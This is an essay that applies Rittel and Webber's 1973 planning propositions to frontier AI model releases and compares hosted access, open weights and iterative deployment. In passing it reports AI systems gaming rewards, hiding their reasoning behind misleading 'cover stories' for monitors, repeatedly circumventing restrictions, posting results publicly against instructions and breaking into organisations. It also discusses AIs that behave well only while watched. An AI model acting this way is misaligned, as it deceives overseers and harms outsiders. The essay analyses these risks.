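# One-shot operations and the right to be wrong: Rittel and Webber's argument applied to frontier AI model releases

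## The two propositions of 1973 and the ways a model is released

In planning theory, a wicked problem is one with no definitive formulation, no final test of a solution and no chance to experiment without consequences. Horst Rittel, who taught the science of design at the University of California, Berkeley, and Melvin Webber, who taught city planning there, gave the standard account of the idea in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). Two of their claims bear on companies that build AI. They held that a planner cannot try out a solution and then undo it, so every attempt counts. They also held that a planner, unlike a scientist, "has no right to be wrong".

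Companies that train frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, make decisions that look much like the planner's. They choose whether and how to release a model before anyone can know all the consequences. How well the 1973 claims fit that choice depends partly on what Rittel and Webber wrote, which is narrower in places than the slogans taken from it. It also depends on the form of release, since a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

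### Tame and wicked problems

Rittel had taught design methods at Ulm in Germany before Berkeley recruited him in 1963. *Why Horst W. J. Rittel Matters* counts him among the founders of the Design Methods Movement, whose members wanted a systems view of design projects. He and Webber presented an early version of their paper to a panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Boston in December 1969. Americans were then protesting, in the courts as well as the streets, against freeways, renewal schemes and school programmes that professionals had designed. Rittel and Webber thought the professions were partly to blame, because planners had imitated the reasoning of science and the working habits of engineering. Those methods had worked well enough when nearly everyone agreed on the goal, as with paving streets and laying sewers, but not once people disagreed about it.

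Rittel and Webber called the older sort of problem tame. Their examples are solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound, and forcing checkmate in five moves. In each case the task is clear, and so is whether someone has accomplished it. Neither is clear in wicked problems, such as where to put a freeway, how to adjust a tax rate, what to teach in schools and what to do about crime. By "wicked" they don't mean that the problem itself is morally at fault, but they do object morally to planners treating a wicked problem as if it were tame.

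Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems. Proposition 5, on one-shot operations, and proposition 10, on the right to be wrong, matter most for the release of AI models. Proposition 4, on testing, matters almost as much.

### One-shot operations

In Proposition 5, Rittel and Webber contrast planning with the sciences, mathematics, chess, puzzle-solving and mechanical engineering design, where a problem-solver can try repeatedly without penalty. A lost game of chess seldom matters to people who were not playing, but a planner's solution, once carried out, leaves "traces" that nobody can undo. A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it, because by then the road has changed many people's lives and the city has spent a great deal of money, which Rittel and Webber also count as irreversible. Their other example is an experimental school curriculum,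 whose effects pupils carry into adulthood.

The paper doesn't distinguish between two kinds of irreversibility in these examples. A freeway is irreversible because nobody can practically remove it. A school can drop a curriculum next term, but the effect on the children who were taught it lasts. An AI model can present either difficulty, depending on how its developer released it.

In the heading of proposition 5, Rittel and Webber call *every* solution to a wicked problem a one-shot operation. In the closing paragraph, they claim only that every trial counts *whenever* the action is effectively irreversible and its consequences have long half-lives, meaning that they fade slowly. Both conditions are matters of degree. A freeway is only "effectively" irreversible, for example, because a city could tear it down if it were willing to bear the cost. Rittel and Webber plainly believed that most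 planning meets both conditions, and they assert it of most large public works and of "virtually all" public-service programmes, but they do not argue that there are no exceptions. Whether a company's release of a model is a one-shot operation therefore depends on facts about that release, not on whether the problem is called "wicked".

The heading also combines two separate claims, that every attempt counts and that there is no opportunity to learn by trial and error. A city that builds a bad freeway does learn something, though its residents bear most of the considerable harm. The claim that it learns nothing useful requires a further premise, that the lesson will not apply to the next road. Rittel and Webber do hold this, but under a different proposition, that every wicked problem is essentially unique. They warn planners against copying San Francisco's subway solutions in a city that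 merely looks similar. The strong claim about learning therefore depends on uniqueness at least as much as on irreversibility, and someone could accept that a model release leaves permanent traces while doubting that it teaches nothing about the next one. Rittel and Webber also doubt that small steps and later corrections solve the problem, because a local improvement can make the larger problem harder to address and each correction poses wicked problems of its own.

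Rittel and Webber include mechanical engineering design among the fields where trials can be run without penalty. A freeway is also a piece of engineering, but the two differ in where the trial happens. An engine designer can wreck a dozen prototypes on a test bench without the public noticing. This meets Rittel and Webber's condition that the outcome should not much matter to "the subject-system or to the course of societal affairs", which applies regardless of the profession of the person running the trial. AI developers can also run trials before release. In a pre-deployment evaluation, a developer tests a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and can discard the model if the results are bad. The comparison with engineering holds as long as the trial is confined to such tests.

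Proposition 4 is that a solution to a wicked problem has no immediate or ultimate test. With a tame problem, the few people involved control the test and can judge the result on the spot. A solution to a wicked problem has consequences over a practically unbounded period, and later harm may outweigh every benefit so far, in which case it would have been better never to have acted. Nobody can trace all the consequences in advance or within any limited time.

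This point concerns whether a decision's effects can be known, while proposition 5 concerns whether they can be undone, and either can hold without the other. A legislature may repeal a tax after a month and never find out what the tax did. A demolition crew knows at once that the building is down but cannot put it back. The combination matters for a developer because being able to withdraw a model is of little use if the harm that should prompt the withdrawal takes years to appear.

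### No right to be wrong

Rittel and Webber's short argument for proposition 10 begins with the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that scientists cannot prove a hypothesis. They can only try to refute it, and they trust it more as it survives these attempts. Research of this kind depends on people proposing ideas that may be false, so scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis fails, provided the colleague followed the rules of research. Planners are not excused in this way. They aim to improve some part of the world in which people live, and "Planners are liable for the consequences of the actions they generate". Rittel and Webber add that these consequences can matter a great deal to the people affected.

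Proposition 10 rests on the purpose of planning and the fact that planning affects people's lives, not on irreversibility or the lack of free trials. That omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because Rittel and Webber marked where one proposition depends on another. They cite proposition 1 under proposition 2, and propositions 5 and 7 under proposition 9, but they cite none under proposition 10.

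Either claim can therefore be true without the other. If a developer can withdraw a faulty model within the hour, this weakens the case for calling the release a one-shot operation, but the developer may still be answerable for what the model did during that hour. An irreversible action also does not always deserve blame. A chemist who uses up the only sample of a compound in a properly designed experiment cannot undo it, yet her colleagues may have no complaint.

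The reader has to supply the step from "no free trials" to "liable". One reasonable argument is that scientists can be forgiven for refuted hypotheses because these, unlike failed plans, hurt nobody, and the remark about effects on people suggests this. But that argument depends on harm, and somebody may have to answer for harm even when it is temporary or fully repaired.

Rittel and Webber also leave the extent of the liability open. The word "fully" appears in later retellings but not in the paper. They do not say whether a planner who took every reasonable care is as liable as a careless one, or to whom the planner must answer. They may have meant a court's judgment, the loss of a post, or simply blame. The contrast with Popper's blameless scientist suggests blame, though their opening pages on public protest also mention the courts. Under proposition 3, they say that answers to wicked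 problems cannot be true or false, only better or worse, and that people will disagree about which they are. A planner who is "wrong" in the sense of proposition 10 has therefore presumably made things worse for somebody, and need not have asserted anything false.

Rittel and Webber (1972) circulated a working paper under the same title, with these propositions in nearly the same words. Rittel alone had given an earlier version, a list of eleven properties of wicked problems, in *On the Planning Crisis*, a lecture he delivered in Karlsruhe in the autumn of 1971 and published the following year. His example of a one-shot operation is a factory, which nobody can build, watch run, tear down and rebuild until it runs well. The last property on the list is that the problem-solver has no right to be wrong, which Rittel explains by saying that he is "responsible for what he is doing". "Responsible"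 is a looser word than "liable". Here too Rittel supports the claim with a contrast, this time with the chess player who may lose without blame, and does not derive it from the one-shot character of the problem.

The 1973 paper is mainly about governmental planning, but Rittel evidently thought that companies had wicked problems too. Many of the examples in his Karlsruhe lecture came from business, including the question of whether a firm should introduce a new product into its production line. He did not conclude that companies should avoid acting. He told his audience that every plan is a venture, since nobody can anticipate all its consequences, and that the planner should look for accomplices willing to share the risk.

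### What a developer has to release

A modern AI model is, for practical purposes, program code and a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs better. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than a hundred experts. Copying the finished weights costs very little. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help, and can also change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data.

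Developers use two kinds of safeguards against misuse. They train the model to refuse certain requests, which builds the refusals into its weights. They also filter the model's inputs and outputs, and use staff or software to watch for suspicious accounts. A person who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of access, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models whose weights, data and code are all free to download. Most of a frontier developer's options fall into five forms: internal use, access for a few partners, general hosted access, hosted fine-tuning and open weights. In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and makes a new decision at each step.

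### From internal use to hosted access

Companies generally use a new model internally first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes this stage as weeks or months of testing and iteration before a possible public release. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have gone through this stage, and a company may also keep a model internal permanently.

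Researchers disagree about what counts as internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls such definitions too narrow and reserves "unreleased models" for those that only the developer can use. The broader usage seems more practical, because staff may also run a version of a public model with extra capabilities or weaker filters.

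While a model is unreleased and used only internally, its developer can retrain it, go back to an earlier version or delete it without harming customers. This is the closest AI development comes to an engineer's bench test, but the resemblance is imperfect. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that an internal research system might be able to execute code on company servers and modify production systems, and that the company may accept weaker safeguards because the users are its own employees. The company may also use the model to help design or train the next one, and deleting the older model would not remove its contribution to its successor.

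The next wider form of release gives access to a few chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits for them without human guidance. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recounts that Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare defences before the model reached the public. Partners in such an arrangement send requests to the model but do not possess it. The developer knows who they are, and it can alter the model, cut off one partner or end the programme. It cannot take back what the partners have already learned from the model, though Glasswing was meant to let them learn from it.

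General hosted access opens the same kind of arrangement to the public. People use the model through an application such as a chatbot, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to it. The weights remain on servers that the developer or its partners control. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a host can still monitor usage, limit how fast anyone sends requests, detect and investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards, and discontinue the model. A correction on the server reaches every user at once. For a drastic correction, the developer can carry out a rollback, withdrawing the model or returning users to an earlier version.

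Even here, the developer loses control of some things. Users keep the answers they have received and can train another model on them, a technique known as distillation, so that some of the original's abilities survive in a model the developer does not run.

### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train a model on their own data, and on some services with their own training procedure, while the weights stay with the provider. Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells such a service called Tinker, argues that this captures most of the benefits of openness, but concedes that the potential for misuse is higher than with ordinary hosted access. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that supports this concern, in which researchers used a fine-tuning API to remove the safety training from a closed model. However, the provider can watch for this, keep its outer filters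 in place and revoke the customer's access.

The provider's control is slightly more complicated than with a single hosted model, because customers have tuned many variants. Correcting the base model does not fix the variants tuned from the old one. The provider has to retrain or withdraw those separately, and it can do so only while their weights are still on its servers.

An open-weight release lets anyone download the model's weights. People often call the result open source, usually inaccurately, since most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private. This distinction matters less for control than for transparency. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are what someone needs to run a model or retrain it for a new purpose. A licence may forbid certain uses, but they consider such terms hard to enforce and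 cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

For each downloaded copy, the developer loses every power on Toh and Jain's list. The new holder can strip out the safeguards, merge the model with another, connect it to tools that let it act on its own, and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. The developer can then act only indirectly. It can publish an improved version, which nobody has to adopt, or ask the sites that distribute models to take the file down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers takedowns a significant barrier to casual misuse but not to a motivated person, who can find a copy elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that checks on who is using the model, and for what, fall to those distribution sites and to the businesses that build on it.

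Developers also publish the weights of strong, current models. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it compared the model with its leading closed model on knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risks. The open model scored 1.2 percentage points lower, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

A developer can also release the same model in more than one form, as Thinking Machines did in July 2026 with Inkling, its first model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company put the full weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and offered fine-tuning on Tinker. If the company discovered a dangerous flaw, it could stop serving Inkling on Tinker the same day and ask Hugging Face to remove the file, but copies that people had already downloaded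 would still work.

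## The case that releasing a model is a one-shot operation

Nobody appears to have published a complete argument that releasing an AI model is a one-shot operation in Rittel and Webber's sense. Executives, policy researchers and employees of AI companies have made parts of it, mostly without mentioning planning theory. This section combines those parts into the strongest argument they allow.

1. Some model releases cannot be undone.
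2. Their effects last a long time.
3. The effects fall on many people who had no say in the release.
4. No test beforehand reproduces what happens once the public has the model.
5. Nobody may impose lasting, irreversible risks on people without their agreement merely to find out what happens, and anyone who imposes such risks must answer for the results.
6. A developer making such a release therefore may not treat the public as its experiment, and must answer for the outcome.

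Rittel and Webber say that every trial counts when actions are irreversible and have long-lasting effects. The duty to answer for the outcome comes from their proposition 10. The other steps are additions to their argument, though the 1973 paper supports some of them.

Rittel and Webber never ask whether the people whose lives a freeway changes agreed to it. A city could argue that residents elected the council that approved the road, but a company releasing a model has no such mandate. Its customers agree to its terms of service, but people deceived by a fraudster using the model never agreed to any terms.

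The claim about testing is also mostly new. Rittel and Webber hold that nobody can trace all the repercussions of a plan ahead of time, but a developer needs to foresee only the serious harms. Whether it can do that through testing is an empirical question.

The rule against imposing risks merely in order to learn is the largest addition to Rittel and Webber's argument. They do not say that it would be wrong to learn by putting the public at risk if such learning were possible. The rule is closer to medical ethics, where a doctor needs a patient's consent to an experiment even if the doctor expects it to help.

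Under this conclusion, a developer could still release a model because it had good reason to think the people affected would be better off. But a developer with no real view about a release's effects could not defend the release by pointing to how much it would learn.

The argument applies only to some releases, most clearly those with open weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists the inability to rescind access among the properties that set open models apart. Hosted models fit less well, since the developer can switch them off. But a change can become hard to reverse even when nothing physically prevents it. In Rittel and Webber's example, from the early days of office computing, an organisation saves money by computerising an administrative process, but the improved process reinforces the existing way of working and makes structural change more expensive.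 A hospital that had rebuilt its admissions process around a hosted model might find it similarly hard to go back if the developer withdrew the model.

### OpenAI's delay of July 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the irreversibility of open weights when he postponed a release in July 2025. The company had planned to publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 the following week. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) quotes his announcement that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He wrote that he trusted people to build great things with the model, but "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that his colleague Aidan Clark made the same point. "This one can't be deprecated", Clark said, meaning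 that OpenAI could not retire the model as it retires hosted ones. The delay lasted less than four weeks.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the models on 5 August, describes how the company tested for misuse that it could not stop after release. OpenAI staff took the role of an attacker and used the company's own training methods to fine-tune the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, both in biology and chemistry and in hacking. They then checked whether it reached the level that the company's safety framework calls "High". OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach that level. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most of the evaluations at least one existing open model came close to matching even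 the deliberately dangerous version.

Altman therefore accepted that the release was irreversible, but not the rest of the argument. OpenAI acted as though tests could be good enough, at least for the dangers it tested for. The comparison with existing models gave it a further defence. Rittel and Webber say that every attempt "counts significantly", but an irreversible release arguably doesn't if it adds almost nothing to what people can already do.

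That defence is weaker for a series of releases than for one. If every developer compares its model with the open models already available, each can truthfully say that its model adds little, even as the abilities permanently available to everyone keep growing. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, written by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, makes a related objection to OpenAI's approach, which it says looks sensible but is "based on a moving target" and was not overseen by any outside body.

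Petropoulos and colleagues come closer than anyone at OpenAI to saying that developers experiment on people. They write that without substantial progress, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the ...". The progress they want is better safeguards, a society more resilient to misuse, and shared standards for deciding when a release is acceptable. They value open models and want stricter conditions for the more advanced ones, so they object to the lack of control. Someone who held the full one-shot argument would object to even a carefully run experiment unless the people affected had agreed to it.

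### AGI as a wicked problem

Writers who borrow Rittel and Webber's vocabulary have mostly applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of intellectual work. They have also mostly had governments in mind. Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, took the term "super wicked" from research on climate policy. A super wicked problem is a wicked problem with four further features: time is running out, no central authority is in charge, the people trying to end the problem are also causing it, and decision-makers favour short-term benefits despite strong evidence of later harm. Gruetzemacher found all four in the development of AGI. He also thought AGI was harder than climate change in one respect, because everyone gains if countries cooperate on the climate, whereas some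 parties may gain from not cooperating on AI.

This makes a case for acting early, but it is not an argument about releasing a particular model. Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, comes closer by going through all ten of the 1973 properties, but applies the one-shot property to laws and to decisions an AGI might make on its own, and assigns the duty not to be wrong to regulators. Doker also treats the omission of AGI from the European Union's AI Act as a one-off decision with lasting effects, though a legislature can amend a statute more easily than a city can remove a freeway.

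The only actual release that Doker discusses at length is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, users fed it racist material, and within hours it was posting racist messages. Microsoft shut it down. As Doker acknowledges, the damage was fairly contained, so the release was largely reversible. The worry is that an AGI in Tay's place might resist being switched off. The argument then depends on whether a system would be able and inclined to resist, which can't be determined from the list of ten properties.

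Doker's recommendation of "dynamic, iterative and flexible" governance is also hard to reconcile with the article's diagnosis. Regulators can iterate only if they can revise an earlier decision with tolerable consequences, which they cannot do if a release is a one-shot operation.

### Doubts about releasing at all

By November 2026, some people inside the leading companies were considering the stronger conclusion that certain models should never be released to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. People were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal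 use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

Some of what the sources told Mills bears on whether a test can stand in for a release. Developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. This is probably the best support for the claim that no test matches a release, although the sources are anonymous and Mills gives no figures for how often any of it happened.

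But the employees worry mainly about control and only partly about irreversibility. Some of them think researchers can fix the problem, and these employees would presumably be willing to release the models once it was fixed, even though the release would be no easier to undo.

As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models carried out the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. If a model can do irreversible harm from its developer's servers, the critical decision comes before release, when the developer trains the model or first lets it act.

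### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make an extreme version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish the period before any AI can kill everyone from the period after. Researchers can safely test their methods for alignment (making an AI pursue the goals they intend) only in the earlier period. The methods then have to work in the later period, and if they fail, nobody survives to correct them.

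In an online supplement, which a commenter reproduced under Barak's *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why the earlier tests might mislead. Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first try him out as the mock dictator of your town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so you learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. An AI that reasons well would likewise know whether it was in a position to win.

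Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) adds cases from engineering and war. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth could have reproduced those months exactly. The engineers of the Viking 1 lander had planned for mistakes by making its software updatable from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update to manage its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and nobody could contact the lander to repair it. An AI developer that counts on correcting a model later faces the same difficulty if the fault is in the means of correction.

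Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had replied to an earlier Yudkowsky essay in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical try and that developers have to get alignment right on it. But he argues that they can learn about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand, and accuses Yudkowsky of treating the need to get the first critical try right as if it ruled out such learning. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, for example, and study how an AI might come to deceive the people training it. Christiano also expects developers to keep training their systems as the systems gradually become more intelligent, so no method has to carry over directly from weak systems to overwhelmingly strong ones.

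Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, makes a similar reply to the story about Bob. He argues that there will be many Bobs, each more capable than the last, and that companies will give them work with real consequences. The disaster would come as a surprise only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks it far more likely that people would see failures of growing size along the way, so if it ended badly, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

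Yudkowsky answers that he never said people could learn nothing in advance. NASA had learned a good deal from earlier probes and still lost Mars Observer. He also doesn't think it matters that the process is gradual or contains many smaller trials. The French army survived losing some of its many engagements in 1940, but France could not lose the whole campaign and then rebuild its border fortifications in the right place. Critics in the comments on Barak's post add that developers could fix every failure they observe and still miss the one that matters, because no earlier system had a real opportunity to take over.

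The remaining disagreement is largely about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, as a commenter on *Irretrievability* points out. Historical cases cannot settle that. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the faulty update, a remarkable success for engineers who had never landed a probe there. Yudkowsky would say that NASA understood its machines and that AI developers don't understand theirs nearly as well. That point is harder to dismiss because it concerns the present state of the science and doesn't depend on an analogy.

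Events since have partly borne out Barak's expectation. The break-in at Hugging Face was a serious failure but far from a catastrophe, and researchers noticed models disguising their reasoning. Whether developers will draw the right lessons is less certain. Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary experience will not force them to solve it in time. A developer could release many profitable models and still learn little about whether the next one would turn on its customers.

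The "one try" argument is strongest as a demand for evidence. If failure would kill everyone, a developer needs good reason to believe that its methods will carry over, and it is not enough that nobody has shown they won't. But the argument covers only systems that could overpower humanity, and it applies to running them at all, even without public access, so it does not show that releasing a weaker model is a one-shot operation.

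### One freeway and many models

The comparison with a freeway fits those weaker models imperfectly, because a public authority builds a particular freeway once, while competing AI companies release one model after another.

Rittel and Webber could reply that cities build many roads too, and that with each new problem there "always might be" some difference that outweighs all the similarities. That possibility gives a developer reason to check an old lesson before relying on it, but does not show that the lesson will fail. Successive models from one company often share training methods, safeguards and users, so they are probably more alike than the subways of two cities. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards is an obvious thing to try on the next.

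A series of releases can still be a one-shot operation as a whole. Yudkowsky gives the example of an athletic shoe company, whose founders can redesign a bad shoe many times but usually get only one attempt at the company. Similarly, developers might correct many models and still be unable to reverse the series' combined effects on, say, the labour market or the security of computer networks. The number of models alone doesn't determine whether that will happen, because it depends on how the effects accumulate.

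Another difficulty is that if a developer holds back a model, a competitor may release a similar one, whereas a city that decides against a freeway does not get one. Petropoulos and colleagues report that within weeks of OpenAI's open-weight release, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. A company might therefore argue that it did not cause a harm because the harm would have happened anyway.

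That will sometimes be true, but it depends on a prediction about rivals, made by a company that profits if people believe it. If every company makes the same excuse, together they can cause an irreversible result for which none of them accepts responsibility. Gruetzemacher had this situation in mind when he noted that no central authority governs the development of AGI. A city with a single highway department has no close equivalent to this problem.

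Releasing a better model later also does not compensate the people an earlier one harmed. If criminals use a model to defraud pensioners, its developer can train the next model to refuse such requests, but the pensioners do not get their savings back. The fact that models come in series is a good answer to the claim that developers cannot learn from a release, but it does not address the complaint that other people are harmed in the process.

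## The case that developers learn by releasing and correcting

People harmed by a model have a complaint against its developer even if the developer learns from the harm. Defenders of release reply that the developer often had no safer way to learn. Nobody can foresee everything that millions of people will do with a general-purpose tool, so a company that holds a model back never finds out which of its fears were justified and which harms it failed to think of. Eventually the company or a competitor will release something stronger, and if nobody has learned anything by then, the same mistakes will do more damage. On this view, it is better to make those mistakes early, while models are weak and mistakes are easier to correct.

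Rittel and Webber also thought that nobody could trace a plan's consequences in advance, but they would deny that a planner can make up for this lack of foresight by trying things out.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this argument iterative deployment. The company releases a series of increasingly capable models, watches how people use each one, and applies what it learns to its safeguards and the next model. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is an early statement of the argument. Eight OpenAI employees wrote it after the company had given outside developers access to GPT-3 through an API for nearly two years. The employees had prepared mainly for dangers that researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content, but they stopped hundreds of users who were attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical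 products and role-play of racist fantasies.

OpenAI had also misjudged the risk from long texts. It capped the length of GPT-3's output because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. When it let a small number of customers generate longer texts, it found that the caps had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. The employees came to suspect that short messages amplifying misleading content were the greater risk.

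This example helps the defenders of release, because a laboratory test could have shown that GPT-3 was able to write long propaganda, but not how many customers would ask it to. However, OpenAI learned about the caps from a small pilot, so the example supports testing with some real users more than releasing a model to everyone.

The employees also admitted that they had learned much less about effects outside their own service. Their internal studies of social impact "often raised more questions than answers", and although they thought GPT-3 and its relatives might already be affecting the labour market significantly, they did not understand the net effects well. A host can find spam in its logs, but not a copywriter losing work to a customer of one of its customers. Rittel and Webber had this kind of effect in mind when they said that solutions to wicked problems have no immediate or ultimate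 test.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) states the main point, that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that if stronger systems arrive gradually, people and institutions have time to understand them and write regulations while the stakes are relatively low. This second argument doesn't depend on the developer learning anything. A company with perfect tests might still want to release its models gradually so that schools and courts could adjust, although the argument weakens if new models arrive faster than those institutions can adjust.

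OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the doctrine most fully and ties it to a view about how AI progresses. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap. In that case developers could learn little about it directly from today's systems, and could best prepare by treating weak systems with more caution than they needed. The company says it took this approach when it initially withheld GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. Developers can then learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

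However, a danger can appear quickly even when ability improves smoothly. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes fifty steps, and a model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the attack about once in two hundred attempts. At 99 per cent, it succeeds about three times in five. People who had watched the weaker model would have seen it fail almost every time. OpenAI partly acknowledges the problem when it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

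OpenAI accepts limits on this doctrine. It expects that some models may pose unacceptable risks even after accounting for their benefits, and suggests giving these only to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI has developed without releasing the AI itself. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls iterative deployment one of the most important things the company has figured out, but says it is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company decided in September 2026 not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety.

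The doctrine also fits hosted models much better than open weights. The employees writing in 2022 noted that their lessons applied most directly to models behind an API, and OpenAI later asked anyone publishing weights to consider how a malicious person might modify them. A developer can also learn from an open-weight release, but can apply the lesson only to the next model.

### What OpenAI learned in 2026

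OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a full cycle of trial and correction with a model that only the company's staff could use. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and during limited, monitored use it repeatedly got around restrictions in ways OpenAI's evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of the model's actions and can halt a session. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged what they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

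The new tests came from failures nobody had thought to test for, as defenders of release would predict. But even this small trial had an effect that OpenAI could not undo. Staff had told the model to report a result only on an internal channel, but it posted the result to a public site where programmers were competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but competitors had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Nobody was hurt, because the model had only given away a useful technique, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous one either.

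Outsiders fared worse in other incidents that year, when OpenAI's agents broke into several organisations, including Hugging Face. *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a New York Times report, says Altman told a conference on 18 November that the company had learned from these incidents, and that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. Katz's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (2026) reports that Altman also said there that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted". The two remarks are compatible if caution means taking smaller steps, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's learning.

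Altman had offered a different defence in October, which Revell (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*. He argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them. That argument would justify a release even if nobody learned anything from it. The argument from learning is more demanding because the developer must notice its errors and be able to correct them.

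### Four defences of trial and error

Karl Popper was one of several theorists of politics and technology who asked, long before AI companies existed, when it makes sense to act first and correct later. Rittel and Webber used his account of science to show how planners differ from scientists, but Popper thought politics should become more like science. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted the utopian engineer, who rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, with the piecemeal engineer, who tackles particular evils such as poverty or unemployment one at a time.

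Popper objected to utopian planning partly because someone who changes everything at once cannot tell which change produced which result. He also objected that a sweeping plan needs a strong central authority, which will tend to silence its critics and so miss the complaints that would reveal its mistakes. A new tax or a new form of insurance is also an experiment on society, but the reformer can compare the result with what she expected and correct it without great difficulty if she was wrong.

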